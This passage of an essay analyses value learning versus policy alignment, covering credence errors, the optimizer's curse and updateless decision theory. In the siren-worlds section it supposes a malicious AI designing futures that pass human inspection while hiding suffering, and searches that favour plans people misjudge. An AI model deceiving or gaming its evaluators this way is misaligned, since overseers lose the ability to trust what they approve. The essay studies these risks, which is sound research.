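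Guessing the farmer's credence from the weather records instead requires an assumption about how well the farmer learns. If half of such weeks have been wet and the farmer knows it, 1/2 is the natural guess. The records also don't help with events that have no record.

Other theorems in decision theory do give a single credence function. The best known, by Leonard Savage, assumes that people have many more preferences. As Broome explains, Savage's theory requires people to rank every way of assigning outcomes to events, including ways that could not happen, such as a coin toss determining whether the weather is fine tomorrow.

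Joyce adds that, to compare how likely two events are, these theories need prizes that are equally desirable whichever event they depend on. Suppose someone would rather have £100 if a coin lands heads than £100 if a volcano destroys their town. They may think the eruption is less likely than heads, or that £100 would be of little use afterwards. Ruling out the second explanation requires a prize worth the same in both cases, and there may be no plausible one for events at opposite ends of a person's preferences. So these theorems restore a unique pair in principle, but they rely on preferences that an AI watching real people will never see.

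Joyce's own solution is to treat a person's confidence, meaning which things they consider more likely than others, as separate from their preferences, with its own rules. If these comparisons follow the usual laws and are fine-grained enough, a theorem by C. Villegas shows that exactly one credence function fits them. That fixes $c$, and with it the utilities, except for the choice of a zero and a unit. In support, Joyce describes a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire. She can still think some events unlikely and count one thing as evidence for another, so her beliefs can't consist in her preferences.

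*Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, Demski's post on the geometry of the rotation, gives an example that also shows why information about beliefs matters. A traveller must go left or right. In one world, left leads to a golden city (+1) and right to bandits (−1). In the other, left leads to a swamp (−0.5) and right to a pleasant village (+0.5). The traveller gives each of the four combinations of path and world a credence of 1/4, so the choice of path is no evidence about which world the traveller is in. After a rotation with $c = 1/2$, the first world has probability 2/3 given left and 2/7 given right. The traveller still prefers left, but now seems to believe that the choice of path is evidence about where the city is.

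A commenter objected that this breaks an obvious constraint, since the traveller thinks the path and the world are independent. In this example, that constraint alone rules out every rotation. Demski agreed that the correlation was "definitely weird", but thought axioms like Savage's cheated by excluding it. Assuming that a traveller knows cities don't move doesn't seem like much of a cheat, but Demski is right that the assumption comes from outside the traveller's preferences.

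An AI that can talk to people has plenty of such outside information. In the comments under *Policy Alignment*, Demski says that none of his choices, including the preferences he states, could show whether he thinks something is unlikely or just doesn't care about it. But the AI can also ask him how likely he thinks it is, which is a question about belief. So the rotation shows that preferences alone don't determine a person's utility function, but people may still have one.

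Value learning, however, depends on beliefs more than its usual description suggests, because the AI has to know $P_H$ accurately before it can safely discard it. If the farmer's credence in rain is 1/2 and the AI takes it to be 3/4, it will conclude that a dry week is three times as bad as a wet week is good. This would happen even if the farmer were perfectly rational, so the problem is separate from Armstrong's difficulty in telling people's values from their mistakes.

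### Values that depend on a picture of the world

An AI that has worked out both $P_H$ and $U_H$ still needs to know what the utilities attach to. One of Savage's examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome repeats the objection that such a swim has no value of its own, because how good it is depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on whether they drown. However much of the outcome we describe, its value still depends on beliefs about the rest. Complete possible worlds, with every detail settled, might avoid this regress, but nobody has ever considered one in full.

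A more practical answer is to trace a person's reasons back to something they value for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values form a hierarchy, in which people value most things for their expected effect on more basic ones. In his example, Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. Suppose the flu is worth −100 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 15. If the AI believes the vaccine only cuts the risk to 18%, it can recompute the value as 2 and keep Miriam's dislike of the flu unchanged. Value learning is most convincing in cases like this, and the method probably covers many everyday ones. But it works because Miriam's and the AI's models of the world both include the flu.

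Demski's 2021 post discusses an earlier post by Wentworth, also titled *The Pointers Problem*. Wentworth argues that people value latent variables, which are things a model infers and does not observe directly. For example, people see a smile and infer happiness, though the smile may be a grimace. They value the happiness, as well as trees, cars and other people, and not the light that reaches their eyes. They also want other people to actually be happy, whether or not they ever find out. So a person's utility function takes its inputs from that person's model of the world, yet it is meant to be about the world itself.

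Wentworth shows how an AI can go wrong by using human judgements carelessly. Suppose it shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in a remote country, but none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a world's pictures include news photos of mass graves, the person ranks it low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

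The natural remedy is to describe the AI's possible actions and ask the person to rank those instead. This is close to policy alignment. Wentworth agrees that the expected utility has to come from the human's model, because $U_H$ makes sense only there. But he thinks the method works only if the person has an accurate model that can represent each action, and can use it to calculate the action's consequences. A premodern person's model, for example, might not have been able to represent genetic engineering.

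The AI may therefore predict the effects of its actions badly if it uses the human's model, but if it uses its own, that model may not include the things the human values. For example, an AI that models a forest as a flow of carbon and water may predict the forest's growth very well, but it still has to work out which part of the flow is the old oak that someone wants to save. A better model doesn't remove this difficulty, because the things the human values come from the human's model, which AI designers can't choose.

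Wentworth still expects at least some human concepts to correspond to structures that an AI can find for itself. A tree, for example, is a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and someone who examines one tree learns something about others. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this. The problem is to determine which concepts correspond to such structures, and what the correspondence consists of.

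### Ghosts and depression

Wentworth's main example of a failure is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. They want the ghosts to actually be happy, but there are no ghosts. One answer is that the AI should do nothing, since no ghost is unhappy. That seems adequate if the person lights a candle for the ghosts once a year and otherwise lives as their neighbours do.

Demski gave a harder case, in which almost everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they justify honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives by saying that the ghosts want it. The AI can hardly discard all of these values because the ghosts don't exist. But these people may still have dispositions that determine how they would respond if they learned that there were no ghosts. They might, for example, stay honest for other reasons. An AI that understood them well enough could predict this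 and act accordingly, so the case is still no great threat to value learning.

In Demski's strongest version, they wouldn't know what to do. Their beliefs would become incoherent, and they wouldn't trust their own sense of right and wrong. They would eventually settle on a new way to live, and the AI might be able to predict which. But from their current perspective, they wouldn't accept that prediction as an account of what they really value. They would want to think the question through first, perhaps with help. So the AI can't determine their values just by predicting their reaction, however accurately.

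Real values may not often be this fragile. A commenter on Demski's post thought that only a few of a typical person's values would depend on ghosts, and that the rest, such as protecting one's family, would stay the same if the person stopped believing in ghosts. One could invent a mind whose values nearly all depended on a single mistaken concept, but the commenter didn't find that possibility especially worrying. Another commenter noted that people who light incense for ghosts may also do so because their neighbours do, or because they like incense, and some of those motives would survive too. These points seem right about most people's attachment to ghosts, but they are less reassuring about concepts such as free will or the self, on which many more values might depend.

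Demski's depression case doesn't depend on a false belief of that kind. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but according to Demski, many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Bad sleep might cause exhaustion, exhaustion might lead someone to avoid their friends, and loneliness might make them sleep worse. Demski imagines that people want to eliminate depression but can't hold this detailed view in their heads. The AI understands all the links, but its model has no variable for depression.

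In principle, the AI should be able to treat depression better than people can, but it would perform poorly if it judged treatments by the human model. Someone who believes in a hidden cause might dismiss help with sleep as merely relieving a symptom, when it could break the whole cycle. The AI also should not try to convince people that depression has gone, because that would change their estimate of the hidden variable without helping the patients.

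De Font-Reaulx's hierarchy helps the AI somewhat here. If people want to be rid of depression because of the misery, exhaustion and lost friendships, the AI can work on those directly, and its model can include all of them. But if someone believes that depression is bad in itself, beyond its symptoms, the chain of reasons ends at a concept the AI doesn't have.

### Translation between models

Demski describes Wentworth's approach as a form of translation. The AI looks for the most faithful translation of what people value from their model into its own, and can then use its better model to pursue the translated values. This looks promising for trees. When a person says "tree", the AI finds the pattern that the word refers to, and it can predict what will happen to the forest without learning to see it as the person does.

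Depression may have several reasonable translations. The AI might equate it with the average severity of the symptoms, or with how strongly the symptoms reinforce one another. Suppose a drug eases every symptom while the patient takes it, whereas a course of therapy leaves the symptoms almost as bad at first but weakens the links between them. The drug does better on the first translation and the therapy on the second. Both translations may fit everything people have said about depression so far, because ordinary speakers have never had to distinguish them.

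Demski raises two objections. The first is that there may be no good translation, in which case he would like the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. He would also like this caution to follow from the AI's goal, so that designers don't have to add it as a separate rule. The second is that a faithful translation isn't obviously what people should ask for, from their own point of view. People who want to end depression care whether the AI is ending it. They can judge this by watching what the AI does and studying how it works, and they may come to believe that it understands depression better than they do. Demski would therefore have the AI use models that people believe track what they care about.

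Wentworth had already answered part of this in an exchange with Demski under his own post. He thinks there probably is a general method for matching concepts between models, provided that it can report an error when there is no match. For ghosts, it should report that it found nothing, which is much safer than returning the nearest concept. He expects such errors to be fairly rare because he assumes that very different minds tend to arrive at many of the same concepts. This method would largely meet Demski's demand for graceful failure, though it would also have to recognise poor matches.

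Wentworth also agreed that no way of handling the errors is obviously correct. An error message would stop the AI from treating the wrong thing, but the AI still wouldn't know what to do for the patient. If a patient now sleeps well and has gone back to work but still avoids her friends, her own model may not determine whether she is less depressed, and the question can't be expressed in the AI's model. Someone has to decide what counts as getting better, and the patient has a stronger claim to do so than the AI.

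## Do the errors in human beliefs carry over into what the AI does?

A patient may have the best claim to say what recovery means and still be a poor judge of which treatment will bring it about. Demski raises this objection against his own proposal, and it amounts to a short argument:

1. Human credences are poor.
2. A plan is only as good as the credences that selected it.
3. So an AI that selects plans by human credences will select poor plans.

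The inheritance argument concludes that the AI inherits people's mistakes. Psychologists have measured how accurate human credences are, with mixed results. The step from poor credences to poor plans needs more care, because a search can produce good plans using only a rough measure of quality, and can still produce disastrous ones when the measure is fairly good.

### How poor are human credences?

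The most famous evidence comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described a fictional woman named Linda to people. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People then ranked statements about her by probability. Costello and Watts (2012) recount in *Surprisingly Rational* that in some versions, more than 80% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Psychologists call this kind of incoherence the conjunction fallacy.

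Costello and Watts think that the task itself inflates the 80% figure. When experimenters ask people to bet, or make it clear that "bank teller" includes feminist bank tellers, the rate usually falls to between 10% and 50%. But the fallacy doesn't disappear, and they trace what remains to noise in memory. In their model, someone who wants to know the chance of rain counts the rainy days they remember, and misreads each day with a small probability $d$, taking a wet day for a dry one or the reverse. If the true share of rainy days is $P$, the average estimate is

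$$P(1-d) + (1-P)\,d \;=\; P + d - 2dP.$$

With $d$ = 0.1, people will on average put a 5% chance at 14% and a 95% chance at 86%, and get a 50% chance right. Random slips in recall therefore produce a consistent pull towards the middle. Averaging a thousand of the person's estimates would still give 14%, so what starts as noise in the memory ends as bias in the answer. (Some pull of this kind is sensible. Someone who remembers only three days, all of them wet, shouldn't conclude that it always rains.)

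The model also produces the conjunction fallacy. The average estimate for "cold and windy" never exceeds the average for "cold", but in a single pair of estimates, "cold and windy" can come out higher. If nearly all cold days are windy, this happens almost half the time.

Costello and Watts tested the model with a sum in which the errors should cancel. For any two events, the probabilities of A and of B add up to the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A or B". Each side has two terms, so noise distorts both sides equally. In one experiment, 83 people estimated the chances of various kinds of Irish weather, using 12 pairs of events. They committed the conjunction fallacy 49% of the time, yet the two sides differed by only 0.66 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second experiment, with 66 people and 9 pairs, the fallacy rate was 46%. The people with noisier estimates committed the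 fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57.

The second experiment fits the model less well than the first. The gap in the same sum was −3.90, and the gap in another sum that should also cancel was +3.82. Costello and Watts pool the two and get −0.01, but the model predicts zero for each. Both gaps are about three times the standard error that 594 independent answers would give, so a small systematic error probably remains. Crupi and Tentori (2016) separately examined whether noise explains the familiar biases.

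The model covers only plain probabilities, such as the chance of rain. Costello and Watts say explicitly that their results don't show that people reason correctly about the probability of one thing given another. Policy alignment depends on that kind of judgement, since Demski's formula uses people's credence in an outcome given that the AI acts in a certain way.

Forecasts of real events give a better idea of how large human errors are. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament in which thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming an official candidate for EU membership. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, analysed the forecasts people held thirty days before each question closed. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the result,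 so lower scores are better. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Untrained people working alone averaged about 0.2, and elite teams, recruited from the top 2% of forecasters, averaged 0.08. About 19% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo. Someone who knew that figure in advance and forecast a 19% chance of change on every question would have scored about 0.15, better than the typical untrained forecaster.

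The paper illustrates three sources of error with a forecaster who must estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Someone who hears nothing about the tosses lacks information and can do no better than answer 25%. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased and answers 36%. Someone who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for one of the two is noisy, and answers 50% if that toss was heads and 0% if it was tails. In the tournament, removing all the noise would have cut ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by roughly 50%. Removing the bias, which was mostly a tendency to expect too much change, would have cut them by roughly 25%, as would supplying the missing information.

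An AI could not remove half of a person's error just by asking them the same question several times. Satopää and colleagues count as noise any variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, including overconfidence. Someone who trusts a worthless pundit is noisy in this sense, but may give the same answer every time. This kind of noise tends to make forecasts too extreme, whereas the memory slips in Costello and Watts's model make them too moderate. An AI would have to know which kind of noise was present before it could correct for it.

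Averaging beliefs across people works better. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averages of many forecasts improve accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome, also reduce bias and extract more information. So an AI that serves a whole town could form far better credences than most residents have, using only the residents' beliefs. An AI that serves one patient can't do this because it has only one person's beliefs to use.

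These results support the claim that human credences are poor, at least among people without training. But the tournament compared people only with other people, so it doesn't measure how much an AI would lose by using human credences instead of its own.

### Can a search with poor credences find good plans?

Poor credences often still lead to the right choice. In the drug case, giving the drug is worthwhile if the credence that it helps is above 0.5. Suppose a patient's settled credence is 0.7, but their answers vary around it with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 0.1. About 2% of their answers will fall below 0.5. Mistakes are more common when the settled credence is closer to 0.5, but they also matter less. At a settled credence of 0.52, about 42% of answers will fall below 0.5, but the drug is then worth only +0.4, so wrongly withholding it loses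 little.

The pull towards the middle does no harm in this case either, since it never moves a credence across 0.5. It can do harm when the possible gain and loss are unequal. For example, a plan might gain 10 points if it works and lose 1 if it doesn't. If its true chance of working is 5%, it loses 0.45 points on average. But people in the model would report a 14% chance, which makes the plan seem to gain 0.54 points on average, so the AI would adopt it.

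An AI usually has many more than two options, and searching through them favours the ones that people overrate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. This happens because an option is more likely to come top if its estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, gives figures for options that are all worth 0, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of three options appears to be worth 0.85, and the best-looking of thirty about 2. With 1,000 options, the figure is about 3.2. Searching through more options therefore increases the overestimate without finding anything better.

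The further apart the options' true values are, the smaller the average disappointment and the more often the chooser picks the best option. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that paper, gave revised figures for three options. If each option is better than the next by 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. If the gaps are 3, the average disappointment is 0.07, and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time. Because of an error in the simulation, the original paper had understated the average disappointment, giving 0.22 for gaps of 1.

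A longer search can help as well. Suppose the true values of the options average 0 and have a standard deviation of $\sigma_V$, the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$, and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. An option with an estimate of $v$ is then truly worth, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\; v.$$

If true values vary as much as errors do, the chosen plan is worth, on average, half of its estimate. With both standard deviations at 1, the best-looking of 10 plans appears to be worth 2.2 but is really worth 1.1, and the best-looking of 1,000 appears to be worth 4.6 but is really worth 2.3. An AI that trusted the estimates would therefore badly overrate its plan, but searching longer would still tend to find a better one.

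Suppose the AI's errors in this setting are half as large as people's. If it uses its own credences to pick the best-looking of 1,000 plans, the plan is really worth about 2.9, compared with 2.3 if it uses people's. Using human credences therefore loses people about a fifth of the possible gain. That could be a lot of money or a lot of lives, but it is much less than we would expect from the inheritance argument.

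The value-learning agent also overrates its plans, because its own credences contain errors. A commenter on the LessWrong post hoped this would be a smaller problem for a superintelligence than for people. Another expected it to be about as serious for both, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior view of how good such options usually are, which pulls high estimates down. A second paper used a similar method a year later, as one of its authors recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction changes what the AI should expect from its plan but not which plan it should choose. The choice can change when some estimates are less reliable. The LessWrong thread has an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents.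 Nine of the labels can be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest of these is 60. The tenth label is 50 and is practically exact. The other nine boxes actually hold 45 coins each, so choosing the box labelled 60 yields 5 fewer coins than choosing the tenth box.

People's estimates are probably least reliable for plans unlike anything they have seen. An AI that searches far beyond what people would think of will find many such plans, and if it ranks plans by people's first impressions, many of the strange ones will come out near the top. People with sensible credences would discount the strange plans, and so would a policy-aligned AI that used those credences.

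### Rare but enormous errors

All of this assumed that errors are normally distributed, so very large ones almost never happen. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the gain from searching.

In a simple illustration, people judge 999 plans in 1,000 perfectly and overrate the other by a random amount between 100 and 1,000 points, regardless of how good it is. The plans' true values have a standard deviation of 1, as before. An AI that searches a few plans will probably find no overrated ones and will choose well, but an AI that searches many will almost certainly find some and choose the most overrated, which is on average no better than a plan picked at random. The table shows the average true value of the chosen plan, with the normal errors from above for comparison.

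| Plans searched | Normal errors | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

People who make rare, enormous errors are the better judges by most standards, since they are exactly right 99.9% of the time. Their credences work better when an AI searches 100 plans, but are useless when it searches 10,000. How often people are wrong is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an AI would do by relying on their beliefs.

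We cannot tell from the forecasting tournament which column is closer to the truth. Satopää and colleagues assumed normal distributions, although their method also worked fairly well on simulated data with heavier tails. More importantly, an AI that looks for the plan people would rate highest is in effect looking for questions that people would get badly wrong, and nobody chose the tournament's questions that way.

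If people overrate every plan by 10 points, their bias won't change how the AI ranks the plans. But if they overrate one kind of plan by more than the usual gap between good and bad plans, the AI will keep choosing that kind, however long it searches. Forecasters in the tournament expected too much change, so an AI that used their probabilities would probably spend too much preparing for upheavals.

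### Siren worlds

More disturbingly, people may like a plan because of what they get wrong about it. Imagine a malicious AI whose only job is to design possible future worlds for people to inspect and choose from. It has to answer their questions honestly and then bring about the world they choose. People have time to check only a small part of each world, so the AI can design one that passes every check they will think of but hides terrible suffering where they won't look. Alignment researchers call this a siren world.

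If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds for the one that inspectors rate highest may find one, even without a malicious designer. It may also find a marketing world, where everything serves to impress inspectors but nothing terrible need be hidden. The people in it might announce all day how happy they are, because an inspector would notice that and might miss quiet contentment.

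One reply is that making people happy is easier than faking their happiness, so good worlds should greatly outnumber siren worlds. If so, an AI that picked at random from all the worlds people found acceptable would probably pick a good one. But an AI that takes the highest-rated world is more likely to pick a siren world, because a world that only has to impress inspectors can usually outscore one that also has to be good to live in. Searching fewer worlds would also help. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future allow only about 33 million combinations, and siren worlds may be so rare that none of those combinations leads to one. But a narrower search will also miss many of the best worlds, as the search of 10 plans did in the table.

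Siren worlds are a much bigger problem for policy alignment than noise is. If a value-learning agent knows about the suffering hidden in a siren world, it counts that suffering against the plan. A policy-aligned agent weights the suffering only by people's credence that it will occur, and the plan ranked highest because people failed to foresee it.

Demski's formula provides some protection, because it uses what people would expect of a plan given that the AI chooses it. People who know that an AI has searched billions of plans for one they would like have good reason to distrust a plan that looks perfect. Suppose such a plan is worth 100 if it is what it seems and −1,000 if it is a siren. If people think there is a 10% chance that it is a siren, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, and the AI will prefer an ordinary plan worth 20. But this works only if people are suspicious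 enough, and suspicion of anything that looks too good will also make the AI reject excellent plans that are what they seem.

### Credences that contradict each other

Incoherent beliefs cause a different problem. When people estimate the chance of each of several separate ways an event could happen, their estimates usually add up to more than their estimate for the event itself, and the excess grows with the number of ways. In Costello and Watts's model, splitting an event into $n$ parts adds $(n-1)d$ to the total.

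Suppose a town has a true flood risk of 10%, and $d$ is 0.05. Residents put the risk at 14% on average when asked about floods in general, but their figures add up to 24% when they are asked separately about floods from rain, melting snow and a burst dam. A barrier would cost 20 points and prevent a loss of 100. Its expected utility is 14 − 20 = −6 using the first estimate and 24 − 20 = +4 using the second. Because the result depends on how the flood is described, "the best policy by the residents' credences" is undefined, and we can't say whether the AI has found it.

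An AI free to choose its descriptions could do worse. If it split the flood into ten causes, the residents' figures would add up to 59%, and the barrier would appear to be worth +39. With a long enough list of things that could go wrong, it could justify almost any precaution. It would then be selecting on error by searching through descriptions instead of plans.

Decision theorists show what is wrong with incoherent credences with sure-loss bets, sets of bets that each look fair to a person but together lose them money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that Linda is a feminist bank teller and 0.2 that she is a bank teller. They consider £30 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if she is a feminist bank teller, and £20 for one that pays £100 if she is a bank teller. A trader sells them the first ticket and buys the second from them, which leaves them £10 down. If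 Linda is a feminist bank teller, they collect £100 on the first ticket and owe £100 on the second, so they lose £10. If she isn't a bank teller, neither ticket pays, and they still lose £10. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, they owe £100 and collect nothing, so they lose £110.

An AI that judged the two bets separately by this person's credences would find each acceptable. If it calculated their combined payoff in each case, it would find that the pair loses at least £10, whatever anyone believes about Linda. So the value of this policy also depends on how it is described.

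Few people will meet a trader with tickets on Linda, and someone who saw the two bets side by side would probably change one of their prices. The danger is greater when an AI makes thousands of decisions on someone's behalf without comparing them. Noise in the person's estimates can then be enough to cause a loss. If the AI asks for a new estimate before every decision, it may sell an asset for £18 when the person is gloomy and buy it back for £25 when they are cheerful. Choosing a whole policy in advance, as Demski's formula does, would prevent such reversals, but it requires one coherent set of credences.

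Demski concedes in *Policy Alignment* that human beliefs are incoherent, and this incoherence goes beyond people's failure to work out every logical consequence of what they know. The AI must make people's credences consistent before it can use them, and it can do this in more than one way. In the flood case, it could settle on 14%, 24% or something in between, and that choice determines whether the town gets a barrier.

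The inheritance argument is therefore too simple. Ordinary noise in people's beliefs usually loses them only part of the benefit a search could have brought. Bias carries over when it favours one kind of plan, and rare, enormous errors that are harmless in a short search can be ruinous in a long one. When people's credences are incoherent, the AI's actions depend on how it makes them consistent, so that method can also cause mistakes.

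## Can an AI learn while it judges plans by fixed human beliefs?

Suppose an AI judges every plan by one coherent version of a person's credences, as they stood before any new evidence arrived. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski argues that this AI can still choose a policy that responds to evidence, and so will usually act as if it had learned from what it has seen. Demski replies that the objection that such an AI could never learn, which would make people's mistakes permanent, misunderstands updateless evaluation.

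### Choosing a policy in advance

The method comes from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai (2009) first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best by its initial credences and follows it whatever it observes. As McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, and picks the best. It then only has to look up the output for the input it receives.

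Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an AI must give the probability that the next ball will be red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy is to give the share of red balls among those left. So the AI starts with 5/10, moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, and to 3/8 if the second is red too. Ordinary updating gives the same figures, although no step in the AI's procedure revises a credence. Dai notes that the AI could get close to this policy by trying many random rules and keeping the one with the best average score.

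A commenter on Dai's post proposed something close to policy alignment nine years before Demski did: an AI should "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI would imagine that its creator had had enough time and computing power to write down the best output for every possible input. It would then give the output listed for the input it had actually received.

### Why fixed credences usually give the same actions as updating

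Write $\pi$ for a policy and $\pi(e)$ for the action it prescribes in information state $e$. The human doesn't know which information state the AI will end up in, so the policy's expected utility is an average over all of them:

$$\sum_e P_H(e)\; E_H[U_H \mid e, \pi]$$

$P_H(e)$ is the human's credence that the AI will end up in state $e$, and $E_H[U_H \mid e, \pi]$ is the utility the human expects in that case if the AI follows $\pi$.

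Now suppose that the policy doesn't change how likely each state is, and that what the AI would do in one state has no effect in any other. Then the only part of the policy that matters in state $e$ is the action $\pi(e)$, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_e P_H(e)\; E_H[U_H \mid e, \pi(e)].$$

Each action now appears in only one term, so the AI can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Within a term, $P_H(e)$ scales the value of every action equally, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The AI therefore picks the action with the largest $E_H[U_H \mid e, a]$, which is the action the human would choose after updating on $e$.

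In the drug case, the patient's credence that the drug helps was 0.2, and the AI had to decide before anyone could run another test. Suppose now that it can run a trial first. The patient thinks that the trial will come out positive with probability 0.9 if the drug helps and 0.1 if it harms. There are four policies:

| Policy | Patient thinks the trial is informative (0.9 and 0.1) | Patient thinks it is worthless (0.5 and 0.5) |
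|---|---|---|
| Never give the drug | 0 | 0 |
| Always give it | −6 | −6 |
| Give it if the trial is positive | +1 | −3 |
| Give it if the trial is negative | −7 | −3 |

The chance that the drug helps and the trial is positive is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance that it harms and the trial is positive is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The policy is therefore worth 0.18 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = +1. This is the best of the four, so the AI gives the drug after a positive trial.

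A patient who updated on a positive result would raise their credence from 0.2 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and would want the drug too. The AI does what this patient would want, although it used the original 0.2 throughout its calculation.

A mistaken first opinion therefore needn't last. If a patient starts with a credence of one in a thousand and treats repeated trials as independent, the AI will give the drug after four positive results in a row, or after seven if the patient starts at one in a million. Demski asks people who think human beliefs are poor whether they also think we can learn almost anything eventually. If they do, he says, that may answer a large part of their objection.

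### Mistaken beliefs about evidence

Suppose the trial is as good as before, but the patient wrongly believes that it comes out positive half the time whether or not the drug works. The right-hand column of the table applies. Giving the drug after a positive result is now worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = −3, so the AI withholds it. Even a thousand positive results would make no difference, because under the patient's beliefs they are no evidence that the drug works. The AI may know that the trial is sound, but it judges plans by the patient's beliefs instead of its own.

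So the AI inherits people's beliefs about what counts as evidence, even where it can revise their initial opinions. Some mistakes in those beliefs only slow its learning. A patient who gives a positive result a probability of 0.55 if the drug helps and 0.45 if it harms greatly underestimates how informative the trial is, but seven positive results in a row are still enough.

Suspicion can do more damage. Suppose the patient thinks the trial is informative if the laboratory is honest, but sees a 50% chance that the laboratory makes up positive results. One positive result raises their credence in the drug from 0.2 to 0.30, and a second raises it to 0.31. Further positive results lower it back towards 0.2, because an unbroken run looks increasingly like fraud. The AI never gives the drug, however long the run. If the laboratory is dishonest, though, the patient's suspicion has saved them from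 acting on worthless results.

Learning also fails for possibilities that the human has ruled out completely. If the patient's credence that the drug helps is exactly 0, giving it is worth −1 after a positive result and −9 after a negative one, whatever earlier trials found. Evidence can raise a credence of one in a million, but never a credence of 0.

The human may also never have thought of the true explanation. A doctor who attributes a fever to bad air, and has never thought of germs, has no view about how likely the AI's microscope images would be if germs were the cause. The doctor could set aside some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but that wouldn't determine how the AI should interpret the images. One response is to revise the starting credences when people become aware of a new possibility. A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), a later post by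 Demski, describes this as part of the original idea of "open-minded" updatelessness. It seems sensible, but an AI that does this no longer judges plans by one fixed set of beliefs.

Some evidence is also beyond people's understanding. Demski calls this problem "the policy is too big". Even twenty yes-or-no sensor readings have more than a million possible combinations, and nobody has an opinion about what to do in all of them. Demski suggests that the AI could instead compare short descriptions of policies, such as "give the drug if this statistics program recommends it". He isn't fully satisfied with this, because a policy written as a computer program may still be incomprehensible, and it is unclear what it would mean to describe one correctly in terms people can follow.

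### Paying for something that didn't happen

The argument that fixed credences give the same actions as updating assumed that what the AI would do in one state has no effect in any other. That assumption fails if someone can predict the AI. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a being called Omega that never lies and always predicts people's decisions correctly. Omega has tossed a fair coin and, because it came up tails, asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

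Paying after the toss gains you nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing, so an updateless agent pays. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page says that agents following either of the two most common decision theories refuse when Omega asks, although they would have agreed beforehand to pay. The agent's earlier and later selves want different things, and an updateless agent does what its earlier self wanted. Demski presents policy alignment as the same idea, with the human in place of the earlier self and the AI in place of the later one.

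A commenter on Nesov's post suggested a more ordinary case. A company comes to your house while you are out, selling its last two $100 lottery tickets, one of which wins $10,000. Your neighbour buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Do you owe him $100? Several readers thought so, since the ticket was worth about $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that your friendship with him also matters, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you were the kind of person who wouldn't pay him back.

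To make the human and the AI disagree, Demski replaces the coin with a digit of pi, as Nesov had done in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Mathematics determines every digit of pi, but someone who hasn't calculated a digit can still be unsure whether it is odd. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski use the example of the googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Intuitively, this digit has a 0.5 probability of being odd.

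Suppose Omega gives $10,000 if a certain digit is odd, provided that the AI would have paid $100 if it were even. The digit is even. The AI has the first million digits in its memory, while its human knows no more than a hundred. The value-learning agent refuses to pay because paying loses $100 by the AI's credences. The policy-aligned agent pays because a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 by the human's credences.

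A commenter under Demski's post was baffled that the AI shouldn't step in when it knows the human is about to lose money. The commenter also found it odd that someone who knew the digit would refuse to pay, while someone who knew only that the AI knew the digit would want the AI not to intervene. Comparing policies removes the oddity. An AI that steps in whenever the digit is even saves the human $100 in that case, but Omega can foresee this, so the human gets no $10,000 if the digit is odd. To a person who thinks both cases equally likely, this AI is therefore worth $4,950 less than one that never steps in.

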